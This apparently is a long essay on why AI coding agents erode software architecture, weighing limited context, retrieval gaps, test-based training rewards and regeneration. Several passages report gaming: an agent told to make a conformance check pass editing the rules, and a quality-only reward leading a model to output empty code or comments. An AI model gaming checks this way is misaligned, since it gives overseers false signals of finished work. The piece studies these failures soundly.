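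One architect raised a violation with his team, who told him that they had to bypass the interfaces or performance would suffer. He agreed and added the dependency to the model. Another also changed his model for performance reasons. He tried a different repair in the tool, moving a class to where he thought it belonged, but reversed the move when he saw that it would create a circular dependency. The third accepted a set of violations because they were widespread and did not harm the stated goals of the architecture. He still wanted to refactor the code, but said it was hard to get management to give him the time. Some of these architects had learned that the original design was wrong, while others had learned that enforcing it would hurt performance or require time for refactoring.

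Regular checking is not enough to get architectural violations removed. *Assessing Architectural Drift in Commercial Software Development* (Rosik, Le Gear and colleagues, 2010) describes a study at IBM in which researchers looked for violations every four or five months for two years. Buckley and colleagues report that these checks did not lead the team to remove any violations. They contrast the IBM team with a company that made conformance checks a standard part of its work and had a formal process for removing the inconsistencies it found. The number of inconsistencies at that company fell over the product's lifetime. However, the company was building a family of related products, so its developers probably had stronger reasons than most to protect the shared structure.

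Agents could remove some of the obstacles to repair. The participants said they had no resources for restructuring and that new features came first, but an agent can redirect a thousand calls without taking a programmer off other work. Parnas noticed that people who wrote old code are unwilling to admit that it isn't worth keeping, and agents don't have that attachment. But someone still has to decide whether a bypass is a mistake or a sensible concession to performance. An agent told to make a conformance check pass could also edit the rules. Three of the five participants in effect did this, though they discussed it with their teams first.

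### What should follow if the view is right

If agents erode code for the same reasons as people, the remedies that help people should help agents. De Silva and Balasubramaniam's *Controlling Software Architecture Erosion* (2012) sorts these remedies into strategies that prevent, minimise or repair erosion, and argues that no single strategy is enough. On this view, better documentation should reduce violations by agents, and reviewing each change against the design should reduce them further.

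This prediction offers limited comfort because the remedies have a mixed record with people. Ahmad and colleagues counted 277 approaches to measuring architectural degradation and 395 to fixing it, and concluded that the field is much better at diagnosing problems than at connecting a diagnosis with an effective repair. They also cite a 2016 review which found that many proposed remedies rest on case studies with limited generalisability. A team could apply everything in this literature to its agents and still have a list of violations that nobody removes, as the team at IBM did.

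The view also implies that agents break the same sorts of rules as people, in the same sorts of places, only faster, and that they do it most where the design is undocumented. The early data fit this, but only loosely. Ghimire and Damian found new rule breaks in 0.29% of agent-assisted commits and 0.16% of others, but the difference is based on 14 breaks and is not statistically significant. They estimate that confirming a gap of that size would take about seven times as many commits. Larsen and Moghaddam's counts of smells in Java projects show no clear difference either.

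Evidence against this view would have to come from failures that persist even when the agent knows the design and has enough time. For example, an agent might have `format_price` in its context and still write a duplicate called `currency_text`, or read the rule against querying the database from web pages and keep doing it. Neither ignorant surgery nor a deadline would explain that. People also break rules they know about, but the team that bypassed its interfaces could give its architect a reason, and he could judge whether it was good.

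## The view that agents drift because they cannot see the whole codebase

In the shop's second session, the agent wrote a second formatter, `currency_text`, after a search for "currency" missed the existing `format_price`. On the limited-context view, most drift starts this way. A model's output depends on its training and on the text in its context window. If a function in a private codebase appears in neither, the model cannot call it, however good its judgement is. In *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) argues that architecture erodes because the model optimises for the immediate prompt and cannot see system-wide properties, so its local errors accumulate. Alenezi draws on 44 existing sources and adds no new data, but the mechanism needs very few assumptions.

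### A codebase measured in tokens

Models available in late 2026 have large context windows. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives the same figure for Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's documentation for its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

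Android Authority reports Google's figure of 30,000 lines of code per million tokens, or about 33 tokens a line. *What is Possible with Gemini's 1 Million Token Context Window?* (2025), a vendor's blog post, gives 50,000 lines, or 20 tokens a line. Code with many short lines uses fewer tokens per line, so 10 is a reasonable low estimate. For real codebases, *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents explore code, reports an average size of about 180,000 lines, excluding tests, and a maximum of 1.4 million.

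| Codebase | Lines | Tokens at 10 a line | at 20 | at 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's compiler | 100,000 | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 3.3 million |
| SWE-Explore average | 180,000 | 1.8 million | 3.6 million | 6 million |
| Lopopolo's product | 1,000,000 | 10 million | 20 million | 33 million |
| SWE-Explore maximum | 1,400,000 | 14 million | 28 million | 46 million |

At 20 tokens a line, about a quarter of the average codebase would fill GPT-6 Astra's context window, leaving no room for instructions, test output or the conversation. The shop's service has only a few dozen lines, so a harness could load all of it. The failed search in session 2 illustrates a problem that should mostly happen in bigger systems.

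Filling the window also costs money, because the agent loop sends the whole prompt with every model call. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for input it has cached from an earlier call, and doubles its input prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens. A cached prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $1.80 per call, so a task with a hundred calls costs $180 in input alone. This cost is falling, though. Claude Fable 5.2 has no surcharge for long prompts, and TecAdmin lists its price for cached input as $0.20 per million tokens. At that price, the same hundred calls would cost $18.

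### How much of a full window a model can use

A model may also overlook text that is in its context window. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* describes what researchers call "context rot", in which a model performs worse the more information it has to process. In MRCR v2, a common test for it, the model must reproduce the answer to one particular request from a long conversation that contains several nearly identical ones. This resembles working in a codebase with eight similar helper functions.

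In scores from early 2026, accuracy fell steeply as prompts grew longer. besthub.dev's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which relays figures from Anthropic, gives GPT-5.4 an accuracy of 79.3% on prompts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and 36.6% at a million. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9% at a million. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but its accuracy also fell, from 91.9% to 78.3%.

Newer models may have overcome much of this. NDTV Profit reports Google's figure of 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon on GraphWalks, at lengths from 256,000 to a million tokens. GraphWalks fills the prompt with the links of a graph and has the model follow them, which is somewhat like tracing imports through a codebase. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. These are the developers' own claims, and we can't infer Neon's MRCR score from its GraphWalks score,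 but treating the numbers from early 2026 as a fixed limit is probably out of date.

Both tests make the models look more capable than they are, because the prompt states exactly what to find. An agent writing a web page is not asked whether the 600,000 tokens already in its context contain a function for formatting prices.

A product can also offer a smaller context window than the model supports. Claude Opus 4.6 has a million-token window on Anthropic's developer platform, but the company's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for it in the chat product.

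### Looking for a function without reading everything

Since the agent can't read a large codebase in full, it has to search. Suppose the shop's service has grown and now contains these two functions as well:

```python
# services/ledger.py
def ledger_amount(amount):
    return f"EUR {amount:.2f}"

# services/orders.py
def is_open(order):
    return order.status == "paid"
```

The simplest method is text search, with a tool such as `grep` that lists every line containing a given string. It is exact and needs no preparation. An agent changing how the shop writes amounts can search for "€" and find both `format_price` and `currency_text`. But the agent has to guess which string an earlier programmer used, and this search will miss `ledger_amount`, which writes "EUR".

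Similarity search tries to match meanings. A tool cuts the code into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, such that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool does the same with the query and compares the two vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

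It then returns the *k* chunks with the highest values. A query like "write an amount of money" should bring up `ledger_amount` as well as `format_price`, although neither contains the word "money". But suppose the agent has to check whether a customer may still cancel an order. The function for that is `is_open`, whose text mentions neither customers nor cancelling. `cancel` and `customer_page` do, so they will probably rank higher. A large codebase may have fifty chunks that rank above `is_open`, and if the tool returns only ten, `is_open` won't be among them.

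A symbol and call-graph index relies on the structure of the code. Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Isn't Memory*, describe one they built for their coding agent, SuperCoder. A parser reads each source file and extracts the definitions and the calls between them. The agent can then name a function and get back its callers and the functions it calls. In session 2, the agent already knew `total`, because the page needed it. The index would have listed `invoice` as a caller of `total`, and `format_price` among the functions that `invoice` calls, so the agent could have reached the formatter in two steps without guessing a word.

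A call graph leaves out connections that are not calls. The customer page's direct query is a string of SQL, so the graph has no link from `customer_page` to `find`, even though both read the same table. The callbacks in Planet Argon's story are similar, because no line of the application called them.

Most agents explore step by step with such tools, using each result to choose the next step. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the agent searches for keywords, views parts of files and runs read-only commands, with no index prepared in advance. In the shop, an agent could list the folder `services/`, notice `money.py`, open it and find `format_price`. But if `invoices.py` has grown to 600 lines, with a function for writing dates on line 450, an agent that needs a date on the order page might view the first 200 lines, see only the text of invoices and move on without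 finding the function.

*RepoNav* (2026) attributes the weakness to the results that agents get from their tools. Snippet searches return a flat list of chunks, and shell commands return raw output from which the agent must infer the structure. The paper considers this problem worst when the agent has already found the right file and must choose between several candidate functions in it.

Different retrieval tools did best on different tasks in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, which has 427 samples from 25 repositories and covers tasks such as finding the tests for a piece of code or the places a change will affect. The benchmark also includes cases where the repository contains nothing useful, and the tools' confidence scores were poor at identifying them. This is a serious gap for reuse, because when a search for a helper returns nothing relevant, either no helper exists or the search missed it,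 and the agent has to decide whether to keep looking.

Duplicates then make later searches worse. After session 2, a search for "currency" now returns `currency_text` in the web layer, and an agent that accepts this result has no reason to look for `format_price`.

### How much of the relevant code agents find

SWE-Explore measures search separately from repair. Zhang and colleagues took 848 issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 203 open-source repositories in ten programming languages. To identify the relevant code for each issue, they used at least two successful runs by strong coding agents. They took the lines that all successful runs had read, had a language model add a few that only some runs had read but that seemed essential, and checked the result by hand. The relevant code averaged 1,578 lines in 4.3 files per issue. Each search tool or agent then had to name the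 five most relevant regions of code, without fixing the issue.

The researchers also tested whether better search leads to more repairs. For 150 of the issues, they showed the same coding agent only the regions that a tool had named and had it write the fix.

| Who searched | Relevant files reached | Relevant lines returned | Issues then solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65% | 19% | 50% |
| Claude Code | 67% | 15% | 48% |
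| CoSIL, which searches a code graph step by step | 54% | 79% | 59% |
| One keyword search (TF-IDF) | 14% | 5% | 26% |
| One embedding search | 9% | 3% | 23% |
| Random choice | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5% |
| The relevant code itself | 92% | 95% | 60% |

The agents usually found the right files but returned only a small part of the relevant lines. Five general-purpose agents, all running on GPT-5.4, performed similarly, and using other models from late 2025 and early 2026 did not raise line coverage above 19%. A single search did far worse, but the embedding search used a small, simple model, so it is not a fair test of the best embedding models.

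I think Claude Code's 15% coverage of the relevant lines understates how much of the important code it found. The regions it returned were enough to solve 48% of the issues, compared with 60% for the complete relevant code, so the successful runs must have read many lines that the fix didn't need. CoSIL returned five times as many relevant lines, and the share of issues solved was 11 percentage points higher. Finding more of the relevant code helps, but less than the coverage figures suggest.

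SWE-Explore has a bigger limitation for studying drift, because it counts code as relevant only if successful agents read it. If every agent overlooked an existing helper, wrote its own version and passed the tests, the helper would not count as relevant, and no tool would lose points for missing it. The benchmark measures how well agents find the evidence for a fix, so it can miss duplication that begins when agents don't look for existing code.

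Zhang and colleagues also removed relevant code from the prompt. On the easier issues, the agent solved few when it had up to half of the relevant regions, and many more when it had three quarters. With three quarters present, adding unrelated code did little further harm. The agent apparently needs several pieces of relevant code together to solve an issue. These prompts were short, at perhaps 16,000 to 53,000 tokens, so the result does not contradict the decline at a million tokens.

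A little arithmetic shows why needing several pieces is hard. Suppose a task calls for five existing functions, and the agent finds each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It finds all five with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If a task requires five existing functions and an agent has an 80% chance of finding each one, it will miss at least one in about two thirds of such tasks. To find all five in 80% of tasks, it would need about a 96% chance of finding each. These figures assume that the agent finds each function independently, which is a strong assumption because functions in the same file tend to turn up together. If the agent always found either all five or none, it would find the full set 80% of the time. In both cases, though, the agent misses an average of one function per task, and it may write a duplicate of any function it misses.

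Bhola and colleagues tested whether an index of the codebase helps an agent. They ran SuperCoder with Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks, three times each, with and without the tools that use its index, which combines text, embeddings and a call graph. The first five files the agent turned to included at least one that needed changing in 84.5% of runs with the index, compared with 44.3% without it. The share of tasks solved rose from 41.9% to 50.4%, a statistically significant increase. The gain in finding files was largest for tasks that involved three or more files, where missed connections would probably do the most damage.

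SuperCoder's developers ran this evaluation themselves, and their control group was weak. A harness designed around an index may search badly without it, which could account for much of the forty-point gain. They also tested OpenCode, an agent that searches with `grep` and has no index. It reached a correct file in 75.3% of runs and solved 45.3% of tasks, and SuperCoder's lead over it was not statistically significant on either measure. With its index, SuperCoder found the files nearly twice as often as without it, but solved only about a fifth more tasks.

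### What long sessions and new sessions lose

An agent may find the right code and later lose it when the harness compacts a long session into a summary. Pant's *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* lists instructions from early in the session, rules with exceptions, and anything the user mentioned only once as most at risk. Even an accurate summary can omit the reason for a design choice. If a developer tells the agent at the start to keep invoicing separate because the shop may buy an invoicing product, the summary might retain only that orders and invoices have separate files. The agent then has no reason to keep the two apart when an import causes trouble, as one did in session 6.

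Larger windows postpone compaction. Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6*, a German announcement of the million-token window, quotes a Claude Code user on working with the smaller window: "Then compaction kicks in. Details vanish." The company suggests that developers no longer need lossy summaries. Google Cloud's *Long context* recommends starting with all the text in the window, but says that summaries and embedding search are still useful. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) is a benchmark of software tasks that take hours and millions of tokens, and a session of that length will outgrow a million-token window too.

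Pant's own example does not clearly support this view. He was using Claude Code to convert a JavaScript codebase to the `async`/`await` style of asynchronous code, and stated the convention early on. After the harness compacted the session, Pant asked Claude to add the convention to the project's instruction file. Claude did so correctly, but then used chains of `.then()` in the remaining files. Pant blames the compaction for losing the connection between the rule and the files at hand, but he is guessing at what the summary contained. Claude had just written the rule down, so the rule was in its context when Claude broke it. The example could also support the view that agents disregard what they have read.

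Even if a new session could see the whole codebase, it would miss some of the reasons behind the code, because they were never recorded there. Shepard and Albrecht (2026) argue in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* that agents need to know, for example, which past ways of working led to wrong fixes. Alenezi likewise traces technical debt to reasoning that nobody wrote down for others to review.

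In the shop, `total` returns an unrounded amount. Suppose the agent in session 1 chose this so that rounding happens only once, in `format_price`, but never wrote the reason down. A later agent decides that a total should be a whole number of cents and makes `total` round half a cent to even. All the tests pass, since both functions still round the same way. Then the accountant asks for half cents to be rounded up. Changing `format_price` is no longer enough, because the €5.445 total for order 8 has already been rounded to €5.44 when it gets there. The later agent could have made the same mistake with the entire codebase in its window, and only a note from session 1 would have helped.

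### Agents that work at the same time

Agents working in parallel also cannot see each other's unmerged work. Each usually works in its own copy of the repository, so that half-finished edits by one don't break the tests of another. Suppose that at 10:00 agent A writes a function to format delivery dates, and merges it at 11:00. Agent B needs the same function at 10:30. However thoroughly B searches its copy, it won't find A's function, so it writes its own. Git reports a conflict only where changes overlap, so if the two functions are in separate new files, both end up in the codebase.

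The opportunities for two agents to write the same helper grow faster than the number of agents. Two agents make one pair, but the 16 that wrote Carlini's compiler make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. If each pair had a 1% chance of needing the same new helper at the same time in each round of work, this would happen 1.2 times per round on average. A coordinator can reduce the duplication by having one agent write the shared helpers before the others begin, if it can foresee what they will need. Companies now sell multi-agent coding as a feature. According to NDTV Profit, Google says that Gemini 4 Neon can work alongside several smaller Gemini agents in its Antigravity coding tool and coordinate multiple tasks at once.

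### Predictions

If agents drift mainly because they can't see the whole codebase, they should duplicate less code when they have better indexes, memory that lasts between sessions, or longer context windows. Bhola and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because they counted the files agents located and the tasks they solved, and an agent can solve a task with duplicate code. RepoReuse, a benchmark that tests whether agents use a codebase's existing functions, includes a memory experiment that comes closer to settling it.

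The view also implies that duplicates should be rare in codebases of around 10,000 lines, which fit into a late-2026 context window several times over, provided the harness loads the code and the agents work one at a time. Duplicates should be most common where the existing function uses different words from the task, or sits in a distant folder with no calls leading to it. Agents with million-token windows should duplicate less than agents from 2025 did on the same codebase. Longer windows should not help agents account for reasons that nobody wrote down or code that another agent hasn't merged yet.

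The failures that would count against ordinary erosion as an explanation would also count against this view. If an agent has `format_price` in its context and still writes `currency_text`, a better index would not have prevented the duplication, because the agent could already see the existing function.

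## The view that agents drift because they are rewarded for finished tasks

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents read nearly all the relevant functions from their own earlier sessions but still duplicated some of them. The researchers attributed this to the agents' "disposition". On the reward view, agents have this disposition because developers train models to pass tests and users accept work once it runs.

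The best evidence that models' inclinations matter, apart from what code they can see, comes from a much smaller task. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked leading models to fix them. The whole function was in the prompt, so the models had nothing to search for. They often rewrote far more than the bug required. In one case a one-line change was enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The models were able to make smaller repairs when asked to keep as much of the original code as possible. That instruction reduced excess editing by a third and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

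An instruction may not be enough over a long project, though. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), prompts asking for good code lowered the initial level of bloat but did not slow its growth.

### What the training rewards

A coding model first learns to predict text, including a lot of code. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts.

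The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for an open-weight model. The team generated about 800,000 tasks by adding bugs to working codebases, keeping only bugs that made existing tests fail and whose removal made those tests pass again. When the team trained the model for software engineering, the reward depended on whether the agent completed the task. The team also penalized exceeding the maximum number of turns and making malformed tool calls, neither of which concerns the quality of the code. At an earlier stage, the team filtered training examples using an agent that acted as a user, ran the proposed code and judged whether it helped with the request.

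Rewarding agents for finished tasks is a common design. *CodeMidas* (2026) rewards its agents only for passing generated tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that work on code generation generally rewards functional correctness, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the reward for software-engineering agents is typically tied to the success or failure of the task. Tests are easy to run millions of times and give a clear result. These sources don't describe how OpenAI or Anthropic score code when they train their own models, and those companies may well reward more than passing tests.

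Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, a paper from Xiaomi, show why such a reward is blind to structure. In their setup, the model makes several attempts at each task. An attempt gets a reward *R* of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then strengthens or weakens the behaviour in attempt *i* according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

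Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Suppose a model attempts the task from the shop's second session four times. One attempt calls the existing `format_price`, two write their own formatter, and the fourth fails. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.75. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.25 and the failed one has −0.75, so training encourages each successful attempt equally, whether it reused `format_price` or duplicated it.

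However, equal rewards leave a model as likely to copy code as it was before. Test rewards make copying more likely only if attempts that copy code pass more often than attempts that don't.

### When a copy is the safer choice

Suppose the shop now wants its order page to print large amounts with a comma, as in €1,250.00. The agent can add an option to `format_price`, which the invoices also use, or write a private copy for the page. Assume that editing the shared function has a 5% chance of breaking an earlier test, that writing the copy has no such risk, and that both otherwise work. These numbers are invented. An agent can often run the tests and repair what it broke, so the 5% is the chance of a break it doesn't catch.

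With a reward of 1 for a fully green test suite and 0 otherwise, the edit earns 0.95 on average and the copy earns 1. Now subtract a penalty *d* whenever the agent adds a duplicate:

| Penalty *d* | Edit the shared function | Add a copy | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | copy |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | tie |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | edit |

In general, if the edit breaks a test with probability *p*, the agent does better by editing whenever *d* is greater than *p*.

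The shop's maintainers would value these outcomes differently. If a broken test takes 30 minutes to repair, a 5% chance of breaking one adds a minute and a half of work on average. If the copy adds ten minutes to each of the next six changes to how the shop writes amounts, it adds an hour. The reward still favors the copy, because a single broken test reduces the whole score to zero, while the later changes happen after the attempt has ended and don't count.

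A penalty only works if something can detect the duplicate. `currency_text` has no lines in common with `format_price`, so a tool that compares text would miss it. If the detector catches one copy in five, the average penalty is only 0.2*d*, and *d* has to exceed 0.25 before the agent gets a higher average reward by editing the shared function. But a large penalty can encourage risky edits. With a reliable detector and a penalty of 0.30, the agent does better by editing the shared function even if the edit has a 25% chance of breaking a test. With a penalty above 1, it does better by failing the task than by passing it with a copy.

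Developers could also reduce the penalty for breaking a test. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of tests passed. With the second reward, an edit that breaks one test in a suite of 200 would still earn 0.995, so copying's lead over editing in average reward would shrink from 0.05 to 0.00025. In one of the paper's comparisons, models trained with the two rewards both solved or both failed 97% of the training tasks. The change might therefore reduce correctness only slightly, but its effect on copying is inferred from the arithmetic.

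The calculation also leaves out the simplest case, where an existing function already does exactly what is needed, as `format_price` did in the original session 2. Calling it would have been as safe as copying it, so the risk of breaking a test can't explain the duplicate. That risk explains copying best when the existing function almost fits.

Some evidence suggests that copying code doesn't help agents even on tests. Ma and colleagues tried eight combinations of model and harness, and those that reused more code generally passed more tests. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a single-author review with new experiments, Kadam (2026) ran thirteen models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and on SlopCodeBench. The models that solved more tasks had much lower complexity concentration, which is the share of a codebase's complexity held in its most complex functions (a correlation of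 −0.97). One might expect the opposite if training on tests made structure worse.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Three of the models solved 10% to 18% of the DeepSWE tasks and the other ten solved 55% to 77%, so the correlation partly reflects the gap between two groups. Stronger models could also be better at everything, including avoiding duplication, and still duplicate more code than they would have after different training. A better test would compare two copies of one model trained with different rewards.

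### Rewards that take the code into account

Zhu and colleagues made that comparison for small edits. They trained a model with four billion parameters on 4,141 programs with inserted bugs. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2. A repair that passed scored

r = 0.1 − e

where *e* measures how much of the function the model changed beyond the smallest known fix. A repair with an *e* of 0.05 scores 0.05, while one with an *e* of 0.35 scores −0.25, which is worse than failing.

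On kinds of bugs that were not in the training data, the model passed the tests 78.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% for one trained on correctness alone. Its average excess edit was 0.050, compared with 0.189. The gain in correctness partly reflects the experiment's setup, because the researchers inserted bugs for which a small repair was always right. On real Java bugs, the training reduced the average edit from 52 tokens to 35, while the success rate stayed about the same (7.4% before and 7.0% after). The researchers also got most of the benefit by training only a small add-on to the model's weights, and they conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference rather than a new skill. This supports the view that a model's inclinations affect how it edits code and that rewards can change them.

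But a small edit is not necessarily a well-structured one. A direct read of the shop's `PRICES` table is about as short as a call to `price`, and the `is_cancelled` column took one line. A strict penalty on size could even discourage the restructuring that reuse sometimes requires. *CROCODIL* (2026) partly avoids this by comparing the model's edit with the one the original developer made:

R = 1 / (1 + α · Dₘ/Dₕ)

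Here *D* combines the number of characters and lines changed by the model (*m*) or the human developer (*h*), and α sets how steep the penalty is. With α = 1, a model edit scores 0.5 if its *D* equals the developer's and 0.09 if its *D* is ten times as large. The model can therefore make a large change without a larger penalty where the developer also made one, but the formula doesn't measure whether the two changes have the same structure.

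Dong and colleagues came closest to rewarding structure. They had a second model inspect all the attempts at a task, run checks where necessary and rank the ones that passed. Its criteria counted reuse of existing abstractions in an attempt's favour and redundant helpers against it. Each passing attempt received a factor *f* of at most 1, and training divided the group's positive advantage in proportion to these factors. In the example with four attempts, suppose the one that calls `format_price` has a factor of 1 and the two that duplicate it have 0.85 and 0.4:

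| Attempt | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| calls `format_price` | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| writes a copy, otherwise tidy | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| writes a copy and edits unrelated code | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| fails | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Even the worst copy keeps a positive advantage, so training still encourages it, just less strongly.

They tried this on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of Xiaomi's own models. After 28 training steps, it solved 62.2% of the DeepSWE tasks, while a version trained on tests alone had fallen from 58.5% to 50.2%. Claude Opus 5 then rated both versions' code on 30 tasks, without being told which version had written it. The version trained with ranking averaged 4.03 out of 5, and the version trained on tests alone averaged 3.70. Part of this difference may be because the ratings used the same criteria as the training, and because the version trained on tests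 alone was getting worse at the time. The clearest improvements were in precision, small changes and fewer side effects. They did not include consistency with the codebase, the criterion that covers reuse of existing abstractions.

Ranking also takes time, which helps explain why developers rely on tests. Claude Opus 5 needed about 2,000 seconds to grade one group of attempts, and Xiaomi's specially trained grader still needed about 600.

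Automatic code analyzers are faster, but models learn to exploit them. Kadam describes an earlier project, REAL, in which a reward for quality alone led the model to produce empty code or only comments. An empty file also has no duplicated code, so a penalty for duplication needs to be paired with a reward for correctness.

Kadam trained two of Google's Gemma models with a reward for code that passed its tests and raised no analyzer warnings. With the best of four answers selected, the trained models' code had about 14 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than single answers from the untrained models. About half of that reduction came from the selection, which also worked without training. On most measures that did not use the analyzer, the trained models were not clearly better than the untrained models when both used best-of-four selection. The larger model's score on HumanEval+,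 an older set of short programming problems, fell from 96.1% to 88.3%. The smaller model's score did not fall, and neither model's score clearly changed on recent contest problems.

These experiments show that rewards can make patches smaller and perhaps tidier, sometimes without making them less correct. None of them counted parallel implementations or layer bypasses, so the claim that the same methods would reduce architectural drift is an inference.

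### Other explanations of the same habit

If agents are inclined to duplicate code, they may have learned the habit from human code before they were ever rewarded for passing tests. The Qwen Team trained its model on about 600 billion tokens of repository code, and Parnas found that old software often contains almost identical functions. A model that learned to predict such code would produce duplicates too. But imitation alone should produce them at roughly the human rate, so it can't be the whole explanation if agents duplicate much more than people do.

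An agent may also be cautious about code it doesn't remember writing, just as programmers often find it safer to add code than to change it. Simple caution doesn't explain why the models tested by Zhu and colleagues changed existing code far too freely. The researchers suggest that models often treat existing code as suspect. Such distrust could lead a model to rewrite a function when asked to repair it, and to avoid calling that function when asked to build something new. However, the functions in their experiment did have bugs, and the prompt asked for a fix, so suspicion was reasonable.

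The agent may instead be copying the code around it, as Lopopolo reports of Codex. When Ma and colleagues put the full source of earlier functions in the prompt, their agent rewrote more of that logic than when the prompt only listed the functions' interfaces. This fits the idea that models copy from their context. But the interface prompt also encouraged reuse, while the full-source prompt did not, so the wording may have caused the difference. Local copying also can't explain the first duplicate in a clean codebase.

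All these explanations could be partly right, and they might reinforce each other. Each one predicts a different response when an experimenter changes a single condition and keeps the task and the codebase otherwise the same:

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen to duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Test rewards | train the same model further on tests alone | it rises, mostly where reuse means editing shared code |
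| Imitation of human code | test the model before reinforcement training | it is already about as common |
| Caution or distrust | tell the agent that the shared function is reliable and that it may edit it | it falls |
| Copying local patterns | remove existing duplicates from the codebase | it falls, even with the same model and prompt |

These predictions are also inferences. Testing the first two requires access to a model at several stages of its training, which its developer has but most outside researchers don't. Anyone with a coding agent and two versions of a repository could test the others.

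## The view that structure matters less when agents maintain the code

Some developers think that much architectural drift is harmless, because clear structure served human maintainers and agents are taking over their work.

Fowler (2026) defends this view most fully in *The Phoenix Primitives*. He describes a typical small service of thirty files, sorted into layers much like the shop's, and writes that "every one of those layers exists so a developer can navigate". He proposes that agents regenerate the files from a specification, perhaps with a different layout each time. In Tessl's *Stop Maintaining Your Code. Start Replacing It* (2026), a podcast interview, he calls existing code "a liability". Yegge (2025), in *Six New Tips for Better Coding with Agents*, puts the shelf life of software at less than a year.

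StrongDM, which sells access management software, already works this way. Its co-founder McCarthy lists two rules for its AI team, which are that people must not write code and must not review it. StrongDM compares source code to the "opaque weights" of a machine-learning model and judges the code only by its externally visible behaviour.

Few people defend the claim that structure no longer matters at all. StrongDM's rules are about who reads the code, and a company could stop reading its code and still have agents keep it tidy. Fowler thinks the borders between components need more thought than before, and in *Compile to Architecture* (2026) he says that regeneration works for components but not for whole applications. He claims that the layout inside a component matters little if its borders are clear and well tested. If the whole shop is one component, he could accept the second price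 formatter, the customer page's direct query and the merged modules. He would object to the new return type of `total`, because the accountants' script depends on it.

### Layers as an aid to human memory

Fowler first argues that a module's size reflects how much a developer can reason about in one sitting. An agent that can load the shop's entire codebase into its context window doesn't need a `repositories/` folder to find the queries.

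The argument works well for small or short-lived programs. In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, Ayende says he ignores the structure of one-off code because regenerating the code is usually easier than maintaining it. But he works on systems that last for decades, and he thinks architecture matters more in those with agents than without them. When a codebase is too big for the context window, clean boundaries let a model load only the relevant part. Heath likewise expects degraded structure to make agents less effective, even if no person ever reads the code. CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and a study of projects that adopted the Cursor editor offer evidence on the size of the effect.

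The argument also depends on agents always being available. Atomic Object's *Write Human Maintainable Code in the Age of AI Agents* points out that token prices may rise, and that a consultancy's clients shouldn't need agents to maintain the code it delivers.

### Ten copies instead of one

Programmers avoid duplicated code partly because making the same edit in ten places is tedious and error-prone. An agent can make ten edits almost as easily as one. Willison, in *AI should help us produce better code*, lists duplicated functions among the kinds of technical debt that agents can fix with little effort.

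The edits take little work, but the agent has to find the copies first. If it finds any given copy 95% of the time and there are ten copies, it leaves an average of half a copy out of date per change. With a single function the average is 0.05, and the failure is easier to notice, because an agent that can't find the only price formatter can't finish the task. An agent that misses one of ten copies can still finish with all tests passing, as the one that changed the shop's rounding rule did when it missed `currency_text`.

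A compiler can find some of the places to edit. In a strictly typed language, if `total` returns a new type, the compiler reports every caller in the codebase that still expects the old one. But no call or type connects `currency_text` to `format_price`, so the compiler won't flag one when the other changes. A team that knows where its duplicates are could list them for agents to consult, but it could also have an agent merge them.

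### Replacing code when it starts to hurt

If rewriting is cheap, there is a limit to how much poor structure can cost. Suppose drift adds $20 to the cost of each change, and a rewrite that removes it costs $15,000. A team that rewrites after 750 changes has spent $15,000 on the drift and $15,000 on the rewrite. In general, if drift adds *c* per change and a rewrite costs *R*, a team that rewrites after *R*/*c* changes spends 2*R* in total. This limit was of little use when a rewrite took several years of work, but agents may have made rewriting practical.

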